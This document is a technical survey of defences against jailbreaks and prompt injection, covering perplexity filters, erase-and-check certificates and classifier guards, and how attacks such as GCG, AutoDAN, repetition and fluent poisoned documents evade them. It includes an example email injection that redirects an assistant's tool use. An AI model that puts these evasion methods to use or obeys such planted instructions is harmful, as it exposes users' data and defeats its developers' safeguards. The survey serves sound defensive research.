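# Assumptions about the Shape of Attacks in AI Input Defences

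## Input defences and the idea of an attack's shape

An input defence is any mechanism that inspects or alters text before a language model acts on it. Companies put such defences in front of chatbots, email assistants and coding agents because the models alone do not reliably refuse harmful requests or ignore instructions from strangers. Many of these defences work only if attacks have a certain form, such as gibberish or a single block of text at the end of a message. Such a condition is a structural assumption. Defenders mostly based their assumptions on the attacks they knew at the time, but attackers can change the form of their attacks.

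### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, and any document or web page fetched along the way all reach the model as one sequence. Nothing in that sequence forces the model to treat some parts as commands and others as data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separation. Its taxonomy of attacks compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

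A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants text where the model will read it, and the victim is usually the user. Usage varies. Many writers call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use "direct" injection for cases where the user types an instruction that overrides the developer's. Direct injection overlaps heavily with jailbreaking, and NIST classifies jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks".

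Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise her two latest messages. One is an ordinary note about a room booking, except that a line in the middle tells the assistant to send the word "confirmation" to an outside address. If the assistant uses its email tool to do this, the injection has worked. The planted line is the payload, and the note around it is the host document. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with much the same setup, in which 839 people tried to get planted emails past a simulated assistant's defences and produced 208,095 distinct attack prompts.

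### Detectors and their error rates

A detector is an input defence that scores a text and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. The score may come from a formula, a small trained classifier or a second language model's verdict. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned their classifiers to keep this rate below 5%. At 5%, an assistant that screens 200 harmless emails a day would flag ten of them.

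The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on what counts as success. In the email contest, a submission succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defence failed to flag it, and the assistant then called the tool with the right address and content. About 29,000 of the distinct prompts triggered the tool call, but only about 3,000 did so undetected, which gives a success rate of 14% by the first count and under 1.5% by the second. Jailbreaks are even harder to score because someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that many automated judges count any answer short of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

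A detector's detection rate and false-positive rate mean little without each other, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, a study of image classifiers, Carlini and Wagner (2017) asked researchers to report at least the share of attacks a detector catches when its false-positive rate is 1%. When they tested one kind of detector on small colour photographs, it caught 70% of attacks but also flagged 40% of ordinary pictures, though its designers had made no claims about how it would perform on such images.

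### What a defence covers: the set A(x)

Suppose a defence flags a harmful request x in its plain form, and let A(x) be the set of texts an attacker may turn x into. The defence is reliable for A(x) if it flags every x′ in A(x). The structural assumption is that real attacks stay inside that set. The evidence offered for the defence has no bearing on whether it catches a modification outside A(x). For a prompt injection, x is the bare payload, and A(x) covers the ways of wording it and the host documents that may surround it.

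Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, write down a set of this kind exactly. In their simplest case the attacker may append a string α of at most d tokens:

A(x) = { x + α : |α| ≤ d }

Here + joins two strings and |α| is the number of tokens in α. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a common size for open models in 2023, the set holds roughly 10⁹⁰ texts. Despite its size, putting a single extra token in front of x generally produces a text outside the set.

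Research on image classifiers conventionally limited an attacker to changing each pixel by a small amount, typically at most 8/255 of its range, so that the altered picture should look the same to a person. There is no such convention for text. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observe in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody inspects the prompts that go into a language model, so an attacker gains little by making changes invisible, and that the only limit on length is how much text the model can take in. Rando and colleagues add that almost any input might draw out a harmful answer, which is why researchers rarely restrict the inputs an attacker can try.

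So each defence has its own boundary, which is often unstated. A reader then has to infer A(x) from how the defence works and what its designers tested it on. The evidence is also weaker in such cases, because it is a catch rate on the sample of A(x) that some attack happened to produce, rather than a statement about every member.

### GCG and the look of its output

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack on which the early defences based their idea of what an attack is. GCG leaves the user's request intact and appends 20 adversarial tokens, which are chosen because they change the model's response, regardless of what they mean to a reader.

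The attack aims at the first words of the answer. A model that opens by agreeing to a request tends to go on and fulfil it, so GCG looks for the string α that makes an agreeing opening y as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises the loss

L(α) = −log p(y | x + α)

Tokens are discrete, so the search cannot adjust them gradually as it could a pixel. GCG uses the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly which single-token swaps would help. At each step it computes the exact loss for a batch of 512 such swaps and keeps the best one. Over 500 steps it evaluates about a quarter of a million candidates to choose 20 tokens.

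When the method optimised a separate string for each harmful request, it succeeded on 99 of 100 requests against Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Zou and colleagues also optimised a single string on 25 requests, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones put to Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model. Strings found on open models also worked on commercial ones. Out of 388 requests, at least one of several strings worked on 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 46.9% for GPT-4 and 2.1% for Claude 2. Whatever the exact rates on these 2023 models, the result alarmed people because a program could now produce jailbreaks that had previously taken human ingenuity.

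The strings had three conspicuous features. They were mostly gibberish, they formed one contiguous block, and they stood at the end of the prompt.

The gibberish arises because the loss has no term for readability. Earlier attacks on text classifiers had to preserve meaning, because a film review scrambled into nonsense no longer has a correct label for the classifier to get wrong. A jailbreak leaves the request readable, so the added text can be anything. The search tended to produce gibberish, but the attack did not require it. Zou and colleagues found fragments of sensible English in some strings, including one that more or less spelled out the optimiser's objective, and had the impression that this happened more often when they optimised over several requests and models together.

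GCG takes a list of the positions it may alter, which can be any subset of the prompt. Zou and colleagues wanted one string that would attach to any request, so for convenience they optimised a single block, a suffix, instead of picking separate positions for each prompt.

Putting the adversarial string at the end was also a choice, though one with some mechanical basis. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found that GCG strings act mainly through the few tokens just before the model begins its answer, and a suffix sits right beside those tokens. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compared positions on a small classifier of film reviews. Ten adversarial tokens succeeded 97% of the time at the end, 58% when placed nine-tenths of the way through and 26% at the start. However, that classifier takes its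 verdict from the final position, so its design favours the end. The advantage is doubtful for a chat model. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that the end was never the best place in a short test of 50 prompts on Llama 2.

### Five places where an assumption enters

Within a few months of GCG's appearance, researchers had published defences that treated its features as signs of an attack. The simplest approach is a hand-set rule, such as the filter Jain and colleagues tested, which flags text when its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it, exceeds a fixed value. The rule can work only on attacks that read as gibberish, and they noted that this property helps "when it is present".

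A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated set can evade a defence. Kumar and colleagues prove that if their underlying filter flags a harmful request on its own, their procedure will still flag it after an attacker appends up to d tokens. They say this case matches the prompts of Zou and colleagues. An assumption about an attack's shape is easiest to check when it is part of a theorem, as it is here.

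Classifiers pick up assumptions from their training data that nobody chose. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a pair of small classifiers that label a text benign or malicious, and Meta trained them on a large corpus of known attacks. A classifier of this sort learns whatever features separate the attacks in its corpus from the harmless examples, including features that come only from how the examples were collected. Developers cannot find those features by reading the code. Meta advises developers to train the classifiers further on data from their own application, which suggests that the learned boundary does not suit every application.

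The same classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer inputs into segments and scanning them in parallel. Each segment is scored separately, which makes it the detection unit. This method relies on the assumption that at least one segment of any attack looks malicious on its own. An instruction whose meaning depends on two segments together may look harmless in each. Even perfect training data would not remove this assumption, because it comes from splitting the input and scoring the segments separately.

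The last place is the test set, which affects what people believe about the defence but not the defence itself. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that defences are commonly evaluated on a fixed collection of prompts that had worked against earlier models. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that typical injection benchmarks contain 100 to 1,000 attacks built from a few templates, and they show how misleading these benchmarks can be. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, lets through fewer than 5% of attacks on the older benchmarks but 32% of those from the email contest. If the training and test sets share the same templates, a good score mostly reflects that overlap.

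### Static tests and adaptive attacks

A static test uses attack texts that were fixed before the defence existed or chosen without regard to it. An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the stricter definition that researchers still use, in which the attacker starts after the defence is completely specified, knows how it works, and is limited only by the threat model. A threat model states what attackers may change, know and observe, and what resources they may use. A(x) is the part that covers what they may change.

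A static test measures whether a defence recognises certain texts, while an adaptive attack searches A(x) for a text that the defence misses. One such text refutes a claim that the defence is reliable, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. The email contest was adaptive. Contestants knew how the defences worked, received feedback on each submission and faced no penalty for failure, although the organisers kept the system prompt and the names of the tools secret.

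Researchers disagree about whether to limit the computation an attacker is assumed to use. Jain and colleagues propose capping the number of model evaluations, because GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image classifier, and a defence that multiplies that requirement is valuable. Athalye and colleagues had already rejected artificial limits on computing power, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. The cap makes sense for attackers who depend on an optimiser such as GCG, but it has little relevance to people who write their attacks by hand, as the email contestants did.

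The same problem had already appeared in image classification. Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting manipulated images and evaded all of them by adding the detector to the attack's objective. One detector caught 98% of manipulated handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it and none when the attacker took it into account, which needed changes only about a tenth larger. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to such images were artefacts of the attacks then in use. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven seemed strong because they disrupted the gradients that attackers follow. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly while staying within the limits each defence's designers had set, so a defence can also fail inside its own A(x). Zou and colleagues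 were pessimistic about language models for this reason, writing that detectors in vision had "universally failed". Jain and colleagues were less sure, because searching over discrete tokens is so much harder than adjusting pixels that an attacker might struggle to fool a model and a filter at once. They left open whether filters were truly stronger for text or the optimisers were merely weak.

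## Attacks assumed to read as gibberish (from August 2023)

GCG's strings did not look like human writing, and within weeks two groups proposed to detect them on that basis. Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas published *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* in August 2023. In September, Jain and colleagues proposed two versions of the filter and tried to evade them. Both groups assumed that a working attack contains text a language model predicts badly.

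### Perplexity and the two filters

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Run over a finished text, it gives the probability of each token in light of the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's cost, which is close to zero for a predictable token and large for an improbable one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cost per token:

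ppl(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model did about as well as if it had faced 20 equally likely tokens at every step.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is different from whether it makes sense. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with three short sentences scored by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning and raises the perplexity to 237, while doubling the last letter of "good" preserves the meaning and raises it to 1,045, more than seven times the original score.

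A whole-prompt filter computes one perplexity for the entire input and flags anything above a threshold. A windowed filter splits the input into short runs of tokens, computes a perplexity for each, and flags the input if any exceeds the threshold. An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose ordinary text has an average loss of 3 nats per token, a perplexity of about 20, and an attacker adds 20 adversarial tokens with a loss of 9 nats each.

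- Added to 200 ordinary tokens: exp((20 × 9 + 200 × 3) / 220) ≈ 35
- Added to 20 ordinary tokens: exp((20 × 9 + 20 × 3) / 40) ≈ 403
- A window on the added tokens alone: exp(9) ≈ 8,100

The same attack scores 35, 403 or 8,100 depending on what the filter averages it with. It raises the long prompt's score only from 20 to 35, a smaller change than the one between the two correctly spelled film sentences. At a threshold of 1,000, which *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) takes from Alon and Kamfonas, the filter would pass both complete prompts and flag only the window.

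An attacker can lower a prompt's average perplexity by adding as much ordinary text as they like. *LatentBreak* (2025) describes attacks that place a fixed template of about 500 tokens before a suffix of about 25, and easily get past a filter that averages over the prompt. Even if the suffix averaged 12.6 nats per token, roughly the level of some real GCG strings, the whole prompt would have a perplexity of about 32 on the invented figures above.

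Scoring perplexity in windows keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the score of an adversarial suffix, but a single odd phrase can then push a harmless prompt over the threshold. Windows also make the choice of scoring model more important. Some designs compute perplexity with the protected model, and *LatentBreak* reports that local perplexity rises much less over an adversarial suffix in some models than in others.

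The set A(x) is unusually clear for a windowed filter, which by construction flags exactly the texts with at least one window above the threshold. Whether working attacks exist outside that set is an empirical question, and in 2023 the evidence came from one attack.

### What Jain and colleagues found

They tested both filters with five open chat models of six to seven billion parameters, using windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value produced by any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so none of those requests triggered the filters. The model was meant to refuse them, and the filters only had to catch what an attacker added.

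At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed one. However, AdvBench requests are short, so these prompts contained little ordinary text to offset the gibberish. The whole-prompt result is therefore weaker evidence of how well that filter would catch an attack inside a long document.

The filters also flagged ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of them on average, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate ranged from about 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues called perplexity filtering "heavy-handed" and considered dropping about one in ten harmless queries untenable. They thought sending flagged prompts to other defences was more promising.

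They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. The adaptive version of GCG minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

(1 − λ) · L(α) + λ · L_ppl(α)

Here L is GCG's original loss for the added string α, L_ppl penalises high perplexity, and λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0.1 the strings nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With more weight on L_ppl, the attack soon did worse than the harmful request alone. The optimiser could find strings that were readable or strings that broke the model, but it struggled to achieve both in the same string.

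Shortening the string to ten tokens helped the attacker somewhat. With λ still at 0.1, ten-token strings succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for twenty tokens and 34% for five. They also passed the ten-token window more often, at 32%. If passing and succeeding were independent, about one attempt in six would have achieved both. That rate would seriously hinder an attacker who needs hours of computation per string, but it would not block the attack.

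Jain and colleagues concluded from this that the filter was hard to evade, and attributed this to the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens. Giving GCG more tokens does not necessarily help, because the number of possible strings grows while the number the attacker can evaluate stays the same. They allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations, the same limit as in the original GCG work, and pointed out that an outsider would also not normally know the filter's model or threshold.

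All of this was sound as an account of GCG but weaker as an account of text in general. They acknowledged that better optimisers might soon appear.

### AutoDAN and the cost of readable attacks

In October 2023, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traced the difficulty of finding readable attack strings to the way GCG edits. GCG starts with a string of fixed length and swaps tokens inside it. Changing an early word in a sentence can stop everything after it from making sense, so few swaps turn one readable string into another.

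AutoDAN writes from left to right instead, one token at a time, as a language model does. It chooses each token by combining two scores, one for how probable the token is as the next word and one for how far it advances the attack. The balance between them shifts with the grammar. After "by", many words can follow, and the attack score can choose among them without hurting readability. After "by inject", hardly anything but "ing" can follow, so readability decides. (An unrelated attack from the same month, based on genetic search, is also called AutoDAN.)

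Zhu and colleagues scored only the suffix, which helps the defender because the request can't dilute the score. They set the threshold at 884, where the filter flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. The table gives results on harmful requests that the attacks had not used in their search.

| Attack | Suffix perplexity (Vicuna-7B) | Vicuna-7B: success without / with filter | Guanaco-7B: success without / with filter |
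|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% / 0% | 96.0% / 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity penalty | 1,143 | 86.9% / 21.1% | 87.2% / 69.6% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% / 88.0% | 89.3% / 89.3% |

The median perplexity of the real user prompts was 126, so AutoDAN's suffixes were ten times more predictable than a typical real prompt. Changing the filter's threshold would not fix this, because the filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push AutoDAN's success below 60%.

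The middle row is essentially the adaptive attack that had done so badly a month earlier. On Guanaco, it kept most of its success rate with the filter on. Guanaco was an easy target, since it answered 28% of these harmful requests with no suffix, and a filter that averages over a whole suffix is more lenient than one with ten-token windows. Still, the result suggests that the trade-off between readability and success depended on the target model and the filter as well as on the nature of text. The success rates are somewhat high because any answer that avoids a list of stock refusal phrases counts as a success. A manual check found that this overstates success on Vicuna by about 10%, which is far too little to explain the gap between 0% and 88%.

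AutoDAN's texts also resembled jailbreaks that people write. Its search had no examples to copy, yet it produced fictional settings and long lists of formatting demands. Until then, it had looked reasonable to use a different defence for each kind of jailbreak. Handwritten ones were readable, but there were few of them and many were public, so a provider could block them from a list. Machine-made ones came in unlimited numbers but looked like noise, so the perplexity filter was used against them. Neither defence covered attacks that were both automatic and readable.

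When Zhu and colleagues sent the prompts to GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, the built-in content filter stopped about 21% of AutoDAN's readable prompts and 10% of GCG's. A filter that looks at meaning can apparently detect an attack more easily when the attack makes sense. AutoDAN was still the more effective attack, jailbreaking GPT-3.5 in 66.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% for GCG.

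The other support for the 2023 conclusion was that readable attacks took a lot of computing time to produce, and that is no longer true either. Li and Liu's method builds suffixes from words the model already considers likely, and it needs no gradients. It finds eight readable suffixes in about two minutes on a single data-centre processor, while one GCG suffix takes about five hours.

They tested the suffixes on 13 models behind a whole-prompt perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000, counting a request as broken if any of eight suffixes worked. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 64.7% to 1.0%, but the rate for their own suffixes only fell from 76.9% to 76.0%, and the rate for random characters from 54.4% to 52.7%. Random characters could succeed at all because every string in the test ended with a short phrase that nudges the model towards agreeing. A representative random string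 had a perplexity of 871, just under the threshold. The filter passed text that any human reader would call gibberish because it detects the extreme improbability of GCG's output, and random characters are less improbable than that.

Li and Liu suggest that scoring the suffix alone might work better, though they did not test this. A sharper threshold might catch the random characters, but it is unlikely to catch suffixes like AutoDAN's, which had already passed a filter of that kind. A deployed filter also has no marker showing where the user's request ends and the suffix begins.

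### Google's tests on Gemini

The experiments so far concern jailbreaks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested the same filter against prompt injections in emails and calendar entries. The injections were meant to make the assistant leak private data, such as a passport number, and were generated by three automated attacks. Beam Search adds a tail of nearly random tokens to a readable instruction. Actor Critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) rewrite the instruction in ordinary language until it works.

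On Gemini 1.5, with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless emails, the filter caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on the smaller Flash model and 68.75% on the larger Pro model. It caught none of the readable attacks on either model, as expected of a filter that looks for gibberish. In a comparison of window sizes, 20 tokens gave the best trade-off, with the filter detecting 90.5% of Beam Search attacks at the same false-positive rate.

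The figures for Gemini 2.0 look quite different. For that model, Shi and colleagues report how often the attacker's best string succeeded, with the filter again set to flag 1% of harmless data. The best Beam Search string succeeded 97.8% of the time, against 98.6% with no defence. A filter can catch most strings and still make almost no difference by this measure, because an attacker who has produced a dozen needs only one that gets through and can then send it to everybody. This measure is closer to what a defender should worry about. The two experiments also used different models and scenarios, so the choice of measure is not the only reason the results differ.

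In the Gemini 2.0 data, the filter cut the best Actor Critic string's success rate from 96.8% to 65.4%, even though the team expected the filter to be useful only against Beam Search. TAP, which is just as readable as Actor Critic, stayed at 99.8%.

All of those attacks were optimised without the filter, which was applied only afterwards. When Shi and colleagues put the filter inside the attacker's search, Actor Critic improved to 75.0%, but Beam Search fell to 68.0% and TAP to 62.4%, even though adaptive attacks are supposed to be stronger. Shi and colleagues suspect an effect similar to the disrupted gradients that Athalye and colleagues had documented for image classifiers, in which a defended system gives the optimiser a poor signal but remains easy to fool.

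The 2023 finding therefore still holds in part, because a perplexity filter does hinder an optimiser that has to work against it. But the attacker can avoid this problem by optimising against an unfiltered copy of the model and then sending the result to the filtered one.

### Repetition and fluent documents

Repeating a passage lowers a text's average perplexity without making the text more natural. A language model can predict the second copy almost perfectly, so the copy adds many tokens with close to zero nats of loss each. *AmpleGCG* (2024), which describes a model trained to produce GCG-style suffixes, used this to get past a whole-prompt filter. The attack repeated the readable request and left the suffix as strange as before. The filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any unmodified request, the same rule that had stopped nearly all GCG prompts a year earlier.

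Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, applied the idea to retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model. Each poisoned document begins with a few tokens chosen to make the search rank the document highly, followed by the attacker's instructions. At first these documents had higher perplexity than clean ones, which would help a defender detect them. After the attacker repeated the malicious text, their perplexity fell below that of clean documents, and the attack still worked.

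Chang and colleagues call perplexity filtering "fundamentally flawed" on this evidence, which is a broader claim than their experiment supports. Repetition defeats a filter that averages perplexity over a whole document, but scoring the document in windows is a reasonable answer. A model scores each token using only the tokens before it, so later copies of a string cannot change the scores of the first copy. A filter that uses the highest-scoring window would still find the strange tokens in that first copy.

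Windowed perplexity checks don't help when the document contains nothing strange. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the poisoned documents from start to finish. The documents invent disputes between sources to make a question-answering system give vague, noncommittal replies. The attack includes no explicit penalty for high perplexity and doesn't need one, because language models produce fluent prose anyway.

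Zhang and colleagues measured how well perplexity separates these documents from clean ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On Natural Questions, a set of general factual queries, the AUC was 0.548. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts at once, it was 0.760, but any practical threshold flagged many clean documents. On FiQA, a collection about personal finance, it was 0.197, meaning that the poisoned document was more predictable than the clean one in roughly four out of five pairs.

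Perplexity carries some information about these attacks, but whether a high or low value suggests an attack depends on how well the honest authors in a collection write. Reversing the rule to flag unusually smooth text might help on FiQA, but it would do worse than chance on HotpotQA and would penalise clear writing everywhere.

### The case for keeping the filter

The filter still seems to do the task it was designed for. It stops GCG nearly every time on short prompts, and SlotGCG, which scatters its tokens through the prompt, failed completely against one such filter. Shi and colleagues note that a language model already computes the necessary probabilities as it processes its input, so a careful implementation may add no computation. A defender can reasonably argue that a check with so little overhead is worth having because it removes a whole family of automated attacks, as long as nobody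 relies on it to stop other kinds.

The filter's main drawback is false positives. The film sentence with a doubled letter had a perplexity of 1,045 under GPT-2, enough to exceed a threshold of 1,000 with that model. Very short inputs are prone to this because they have few other tokens to offset an improbable one. Shi and colleagues warn that computer code, web addresses and mathematics may score high for reasons unrelated to an attack, and that no single threshold or window size is likely to suit every topic. A web address, for example, can contain a long random identifier that no model could predict, and the filter could not easily distinguish it from an adversarial suffix because it measures only perplexity.

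How often this happens in practice is less certain, because the warning is an expectation and the 1% false-positive rate in the Gemini 1.5 tests comes from emails. That rate may be realistic for an email assistant, but it is weak evidence about a coding agent, whose input is largely code, file paths and error logs. The agent's developer could raise the threshold until normal traffic passes, but each increase would also let through attacks with higher perplexity. If some windows of ordinary code had a perplexity of 10,000 (another invented figure), a threshold high enough to pass them would also pass the adversarial tokens in the earlier example, which had a perplexity of 8,100.

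When attacks are rare, even a modest error rate produces far more false alarms than true detections. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains a GCG string, and that the filter catches every one but also flags 6.3% of the other prompts, the average Jain and colleagues measured. It would raise about 63 false alarms for each real attack. Refusing every flagged prompt would be unreasonable at that ratio. Zhu and colleagues likewise suggest passing flagged prompts on for further checks, such as manual review. The filter is still useful this way, but about 6% of all traffic would need a second check.

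The filter's benefit has also been shrinking, because developers can train models to resist strange strings directly. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful injections, including ones from Beam Search. Shi and colleagues then ran new attacks on it with no external defence. Beam Search's success rate fell from 74.8% on Gemini 2.0 to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 in the email scenario, and from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario. TAP, which writes in plain English, still succeeded 53.6% and 94.6% of the time, respectively.

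## Attacks assumed to be one short block in a known place (from September 2023)

In September 2023, Kumar and colleagues published a certified defence called erase-and-check. Unlike a perplexity filter, it still works when the added text is fluent. It assumes that the attacker has left the harmful request intact and added a short run of tokens to it, in the simplest case at the end, as GCG does.

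### How erase-and-check works

Erase-and-check runs an ordinary safety filter many times on one prompt. The filter is a classifier that labels text harmful or harmless, and it is easy to fool on its own. Kumar and colleagues trained a small classifier that detected every harmful request in their test set, but when they used GCG to add 20-token suffixes to those requests, it detected none.

In the simplest version, the defender picks a maximum number of tokens, d, and the procedure has three steps:

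1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any of these versions.

Suppose a harmful request has 12 tokens, the attacker appends six more, and d is 10. After six deletions, the filter receives the original request and flags it. The remaining four deletions cut into the request and may leave a useless fragment, but one flag is enough. The defender does not need to know the suffix's length, because the procedure tries every length up to ten.

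The general proof is just as short. Write P for the request, α for the added tokens and Eᵢ for the prompt with its last i tokens deleted. If α has at most d tokens, the procedure checks the version with exactly |α| tokens deleted, and that version is P. So whenever the filter flags P, erase-and-check flags P + α. Counting a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, and averaging over any collection of harmful requests, this gives

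average of erase-and-check(P + α) ≥ average of filter(P), whenever |α| ≤ d

The same argument covers a filter that gives random answers, with probabilities in place of ones and zeros.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found α, so it also covers suffixes that no existing attack would produce. The defender can measure the guarantee without any attacks by running the filter on plain harmful requests, because its accuracy on those carries over to the same requests with any suffix the proof covers.

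Certificates for image classifiers often rely on a majority vote over altered copies of the input. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the same deletions could never certify a suffix longer than d/2, because too many of the versions would still contain adversarial tokens. Their own rule, under which a single flag decides the outcome, certifies suffixes up to length d.

A single mistake by the filter is also enough to block a harmless prompt. Kumar and colleagues offer no guarantee against this because, they argue, users have no motive to make their own harmless requests look harmful. That argument is convincing for jailbreaks but less so for prompt injection, where a stranger might plant text in a legitimate email to get it blocked.

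### What each assumption costs

Kumar and colleagues describe three modes, which differ in where the attacker may add tokens. Suffix mode allows one block at the end. Insertion mode allows one block anywhere, so the procedure deletes every possible block of up to d tokens. Infusion mode allows up to d tokens scattered anywhere, so the procedure deletes every possible combination of up to d tokens. The same proof works in each mode, because one of the deletions must remove exactly what the attacker added, but the number of deletions grows enormously from suffix mode to infusion mode.

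| Mode | What the attacker may add | Growth for a prompt of n tokens | Filter runs for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | One block at the end | d | 21 (d = 20) |
| Insertion | One block anywhere | n × d | 1,811 (d = 20) |
| Infusion | Separate tokens anywhere | nᵈ | 166,751 (d = 3) |

Each count includes one run on the unaltered prompt. For insertion, 100 starting points and 20 lengths give 2,000 blocks, of which 190 would run past the end of the prompt. For infusion, there are 100 ways to delete one token, 4,950 ways to delete two and 161,700 ways to delete three.

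Three scattered tokens are far fewer than the 20 that GCG uses. Allowing 20 scattered tokens in a 100-token prompt would require about 7 × 10²⁰ filter runs, which would take more than 20 million years at a million runs per second. The proof would still be valid, but nobody could run the defence. The suffix certificate is practical to run because it assumes the attacker's tokens form one block at the end of the prompt, which excludes almost all the ways an attacker could use 20 tokens.

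Some of these assumptions take much more computation to relax than others. In suffix mode, raising the maximum length d from 20 to 40 tokens adds only 20 filter runs, so an attacker gains little by using a slightly longer suffix. Letting the block sit anywhere multiplies the number of runs by nearly the length of the prompt. Allowing several separate blocks adds the most runs. By Kumar and colleagues' formula of (nd)ᵏ for k blocks, even two blocks of up to 20 tokens each could require up to four million runs on a 100-token prompt.

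In 2023 there was little reason to run infusion mode, which needed more computation than insertion mode. GCG and AutoDAN fell under the suffix and insertion modes, and Kumar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no infusion attacks. They included infusion mode to show that the method could handle threats that might emerge later.

### Certified accuracy and false alarms

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters: Llama 2, which they prompted to classify requests, and DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task. Certified accuracy was 92% with Llama 2, on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and 100% with DistilBERT, on 120 of them. These figures apply to all three modes and any value of d, because they are the filters' accuracy on plain requests.

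A certified accuracy of 92% therefore means that for 92% of these requests, no attack within the assumed set can hide the request from the filter. It doesn't measure the share of attacks that the defence stops. The filter misses the other 8% even in their plain wording, so there is no detection to carry over to attacked versions. The 100% figure is weak evidence about harmful requests phrased in another style, because the 120 test requests came from the same collection as the 400 used to train and tune the classifier.

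On harmless prompts in suffix mode, accuracy stayed above 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT for every d up to 30. Wider modes give the filter more chances to make a mistake. Llama 2's accuracy fell faster in insertion mode. Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 deleted tokens when testing it in that mode, and at only three in infusion mode. DistilBERT did better, passing 98.3% of harmless prompts in insertion mode with d = 30 and 99.2% in infusion mode with d = 6. But the infusion setting took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single check.

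Kumar and colleagues told the Llama 2 filter to answer "not harmful" when a request was unclear or incomplete, and they trained the DistilBERT filter on harmless prompts with pieces missing. Without these steps, the fragments left by the deletions would probably have caused many more false alarms.

The harmless prompts were also very short, averaging about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt contains only 105 contiguous blocks, however large d is. This is probably why the average time in insertion mode barely rose, from 0.28 to 0.30 seconds, as d went from 10 to 30. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how long the 1,811 filter runs for a 100-token message would take, let alone the nearly 20,000 for a 1,000-token email.

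Some false alarms follow from the guarantee. Erase-and-check must flag any text that starts with a request the filter flags and continues for no more than d tokens, even if those tokens make the request innocent. For example, if the filter would flag "How do people break into cars", erase-and-check also flags "How do people break into cars, and how can I stop them?" Kumar and colleagues' harmless prompts, which ChatGPT wrote, covered subjects such as solar energy and Halloween traditions, so they were unlikely to reveal this problem.

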